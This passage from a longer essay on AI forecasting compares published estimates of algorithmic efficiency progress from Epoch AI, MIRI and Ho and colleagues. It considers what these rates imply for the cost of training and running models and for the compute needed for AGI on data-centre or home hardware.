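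Cotra now works at METR, and her latest forecasts rely on its time horizons instead of biological anchors. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year, and a 5% chance of AI that outperforms top human experts across the board, according to a summary of her post on Planned Obsolescence. Within a few months, she wrote in a follow-up that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

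## How better algorithms lower the hardware requirement

The rate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra got more wrong than any other rate, determines how long a shortage of hardware would last. Training the same model with a hundredth of the computation helps a developer as much as making its chips a hundred times faster. Published estimates of how long a hundredfold gain takes range from about one year to more than four.

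### Fixing the performance and counting the compute

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by tracking how much training compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance over time. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares gpt-oss-20b's score with those of older GPT models that used more compute, and concludes that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of two to five each year.

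Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that the estimated compute savings from better algorithms depend on the performance level chosen as the target. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so new methods seem to save little. For a hard target, an old method might have needed an arbitrarily large amount of compute, so better algorithms seem to explain nearly all of the progress.

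Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided picking a single level. They collected results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 and fitted a version of Hoffmann's formula in which parameters and text become more useful every year:

effective parameters = N × e^(gt)

effective tokens = D × e^(ht)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the yearly rates of improvement. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate g + h even with no new chips. The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). This is a 2.7-fold reduction each year, which people usually round to three.

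Loss on old texts says little about whether a model can write software. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 tests into one scale of capability. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores about 50% on it, so even models that never took the same test can be compared. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln F + b

where F is the training compute, k is how much capability a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. To find k, they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained each generation in several sizes by the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

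e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 a year

k is the weak point because it comes from only twelve models. The first two Llama generations imply yearly improvement by factors of about 5 and 4, and Llama 3.1 implies a factor of 20. Given the statistical error in each estimate, the true factor could be anywhere from 1 (no progress) to 50.

### Why one estimate is twenty times another

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. The paper measures how quickly later developers can reproduce a capability that somebody has already reached. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten tests, it draws a line through the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model. The compute required falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and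 about 60-fold a year on an average that gives more weight to the scores with better data.

These trend lines rest on very few models. The slowest fell twofold a year and the steepest 30,000-fold. Epoch AI gives an extreme example of this problem. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from those two models would give a 240-million-fold improvement a year.

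A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had produced the high estimate. When the post's author removed both, the average fell only to 44× per year and the median stayed at 16×. The critic withdrew the objection but still considered the figures too high, because newer models have had more training aimed at the tests and many of them reason at length before answering, which shifts some of the compute from training to running. Their forecasts were nevertheless close. The author expected the compute needed for a model as good as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, to fall 20-fold by September 2026, and the critic expected it to fall 13-fold.

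Much of the difference between the estimates comes from what they count. The 2024 paper covers only pretraining and ends in 2023, before reasoning models. The 2025 paper includes some gains from later training but leaves out models known to have learned from a larger model's output, a technique called distillation. MIRI includes these models, which is reasonable because anyone trying to catch up will use existing models.

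| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute per year | Years to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models, without distillation | 6× (1× to 50×) | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI, one author's guess | All training | 10× (2× to 50×) | 2.0 |
| MIRI, median | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× | 1.7 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 60× | 1.1 |

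Even the slowest of these central estimates is much faster than hardware progress, which at its long-run rate would take eleven years to give a hundredfold gain. But the estimates are not precise enough to justify their decimals. The guess in the third row comes from a researcher who worked on some of the other estimates, and he says his answer could easily change. He doubts the figures partly because the statistical methods assume that all companies have equally good algorithms at any given time, which is false and could push the result either way.

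### Cheaper to train, but how much cheaper to run?

All these rates are for training, but a home computer only has to run the finished model, and the compute needed for that probably falls more slowly. Under Chinchilla's rule, a model trained with a hundredth of the compute has a tenth of the parameters and is trained on a tenth of the text, so running it takes a tenth of the arithmetic per token. If the compute needed for training falls sixfold a year, the compute needed for running falls only about 2.4-fold, and a hundredfold reduction takes 5.1 years for running instead of the 2.6 it takes for training.

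The saving could be smaller still if better methods mainly reduce the amount of text a model needs. Ho and colleagues attributed 17% of the progress from a 2012 network to GPT-3 to better use of data, and only 2% to better use of parameters. Most of the rest came from larger models and more text. The split between data and parameters is unreliable, though, because small changes to the fitting procedure can reverse it.

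*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a more direct estimate by tracking the cost of running models through a set of tests. To isolate the effect of algorithms, it looks only at open models, where competition leaves little room for changes in profit, and divides out the fall in hardware prices. It finds that better algorithms cut the cost about threefold a year, a rate that gives a hundredfold gain in 4.2 years. Chips also become 1.5 times better value each year, so the combined saving is 4.5-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues base on this their prediction that the cost of a fixed workload will fall at least fourfold a year.

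### What a home computer can run

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone may download and run them, but some need far more memory than a home computer has. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 21 RTX 5090s. The gap between open models and the best closed ones therefore doesn't measure the gap between home computers and data centres.

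Epoch AI has studied how long open-weight models take to match the best models on tests. According to a copy of its findings on Longterm Wiki, saved in March 2026, open-weight models of any size took 5 to 22 months, and those small enough to run on a single RTX 5090 took 6 to 12 months. A small open model can't be ahead of the best open model of any size, so the narrower range must reflect different tests and dates.

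The study counted models with up to 40 billion parameters as fitting on the card. At 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up 20 GB of the card's 32 GB, leaving some room for the key-value cache. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* likewise puts the delay before leading performance reaches consumer hardware at under a year. If that continued, a gaming computer would match GPT-6 Astra's results on such tests by about September 2027.

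Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so small models may take somewhat longer to match larger ones in ordinary use than their test scores suggest.

Claims about even smaller machines need more caution. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reports in *Gemma 4 vs GPT-4o* that Google's Gemma 4 E4B, a 2026 model that runs on a phone, matches GPT-4o, which was released two years earlier. His comparison uses HumanEval, an old set of short programming exercises. He also calculates that the number of parameters needed for that score fell 450-fold in 23 months, but this relies on an estimate of GPT-4o's size, which OpenAI has never published. Matching GPT-4o at writing short functions on a phone is impressive, but it doesn't show that the smaller model is as good at other tasks.

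### Price per token and price per task

For a fixed level of performance, the price per token of using a large model has fallen even faster than the compute needed to train one. The median fall in MIRI's data is 37-fold a year. An Epoch AI study that MIRI cites found that prices fell 9-fold, 40-fold and 900-fold a year for three different levels of ability.

An employer, however, pays for a finished piece of work:

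cost per task = price per token × tokens per task

Reasoning models use far more tokens, so the cost per task falls more slowly than the price per token. MIRI compared two Chinese models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second came out seven and a half months later, took about a tenth of the training compute and did better on tests. Its price per token was similar, but it used so many more tokens that it cost more to run.

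*The Price of Progress* avoids this problem by measuring the cost of completing a whole test. For leading models, the cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. If MIRI's 37-fold fall in token prices applied to the same models, the number of tokens per task must have grown about four- to sevenfold a year, though this comparison is rough because the two datasets differ. Genewein and colleagues cite another estimate, that the price of a given test score fell 13-fold a year. All these figures include the effects of better chips, more efficient software for serving customers and price competition, so they overstate the contribution of algorithms.

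The newest AI abilities can stay expensive even when the price of older ones falls steeply. *The Price of Progress* notes that much of the recent progress on difficult tests required more expensive models. Genewein and colleagues add that a large share of useful work may require the best model available, particularly where people compete. For example, a company that defends its network with last year's AI may lose to an attacker using this year's, even if the older AI costs very little.

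### Gains that appear only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the threefold yearly gain comes from a steady supply of improvements that help everyone. The team trained small language models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. Most of the inventions reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Combined, they gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the kind of network that most language models used before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains predicts 22-fold.

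The researchers could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, even with generous allowances for inventions they didn't test, such as better data. The trend in the 2024 paper implies a 22,000-fold gain over about a decade.

They found most of the missing gain by making the models larger. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold within their experiments. Extended to the training runs of 2023, it would be 352-fold. Switching from Kaplan's advice on model size to Hoffmann's adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else adds 2.6:

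352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

On a logarithmic scale, the two improvements whose benefit grows with compute account for 88% of the total gain. For a model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have cut the compute needed by only a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold gain over the same period from chips that double in performance every two years.

The yearly rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the baseline. Suppose a company trains the same kind of transformer every year, using four times as much compute each time, and invents nothing. Its algorithmic efficiency would appear to rise by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with size, but it wouldn't rise at all relative to an ordinary transformer.

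If Gundlach and colleagues are right, better algorithms can't fully replace more chips. If Dettmers's limit arrives and training runs stop growing, much of the measured algorithmic progress would stop too. Researchers would also find it harder to discover methods that help only at large scale, because these can look useless in small experiments.

None of the LSTM runs used more than about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figures for 2023 depend on extrapolating by five orders of magnitude. Few people have tried to tune a large LSTM, and better settings might narrow the gap. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which this explanation doesn't account for.

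Better training data probably explains some of that improvement. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter the pages heavily and add text that other models generated for training. Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, can save even more. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance and took 3% of the compute to train. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

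### Applying the rates to AGI

No one can measure how fast the compute needed for AGI is falling, because such measurements start from a system that already has the ability in question. MIRI's rate measures progress by developers who know that a result is possible, often know roughly how someone achieved it, and can train on the output of the model that first achieved it. The first developer of AGI would have none of these advantages.

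The hardware requirement depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. In 2023, Barnett's central estimate for transformative AI was 10³² FLOP with that year's algorithms. The table shows how much of this requirement would remain after three years of progress at different rates, and how long Colossus 2 would take to meet it at 40% utilisation.

| Fall in compute per year | Requirement in 2026 | Time on Colossus 2 |
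|---|---|---|
| None | 10³² FLOP | 3,600 years |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 130 years |
| 6× | 4.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 17 years |
| 20×, MIRI's overall estimate for catching up | 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 5 months |

Today's largest data centre would be sufficient according to the last row, but that row uses a rate for copying existing abilities to predict the compute needed for a new one. The sixfold rate is the better guide because it comes from models that were the most capable of their time. Using it still requires assuming that better algorithms reduce the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, which Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to test.

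However, progress at the frontier doesn't depend entirely on bigger machines. On the 2025 capability scale, leading models gained 0.55 points a year. With training compute held constant, they would still have gained about 0.3 points a year, though the true figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. GPT-5 is 1.05 points above the original GPT-4, a distance that algorithms and data alone would cover in three and a half years at 0.3 points a year. So if hardware stopped improving, AI progress would slow but not stop, unless most of the 0.3-point gain turns out to depend on growing training runs.

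The record of smaller models catching up with larger ones is much more relevant to running an existing AGI than to building the first one. The first developer could train smaller models on the AGI's output, and other developers would know that AGI was possible. Methods that work only at large scale would still help, because a data centre could do the training and a home computer would only have to run the resulting model.

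Byrnes allows three years for this kind of improvement. If better algorithms cut the computation needed to run an AGI by a factor of three each year, they would cut it by a factor of 27 in three years. An AGI that initially needed the speed of 27 RTX 4090s could then run on one, if it also fitted in the card's memory. An AGI that initially needed a thousand would take more than six years to get there. Byrnes could still be right in that case, but only if somebody found a method that improved efficiency much more than usual.
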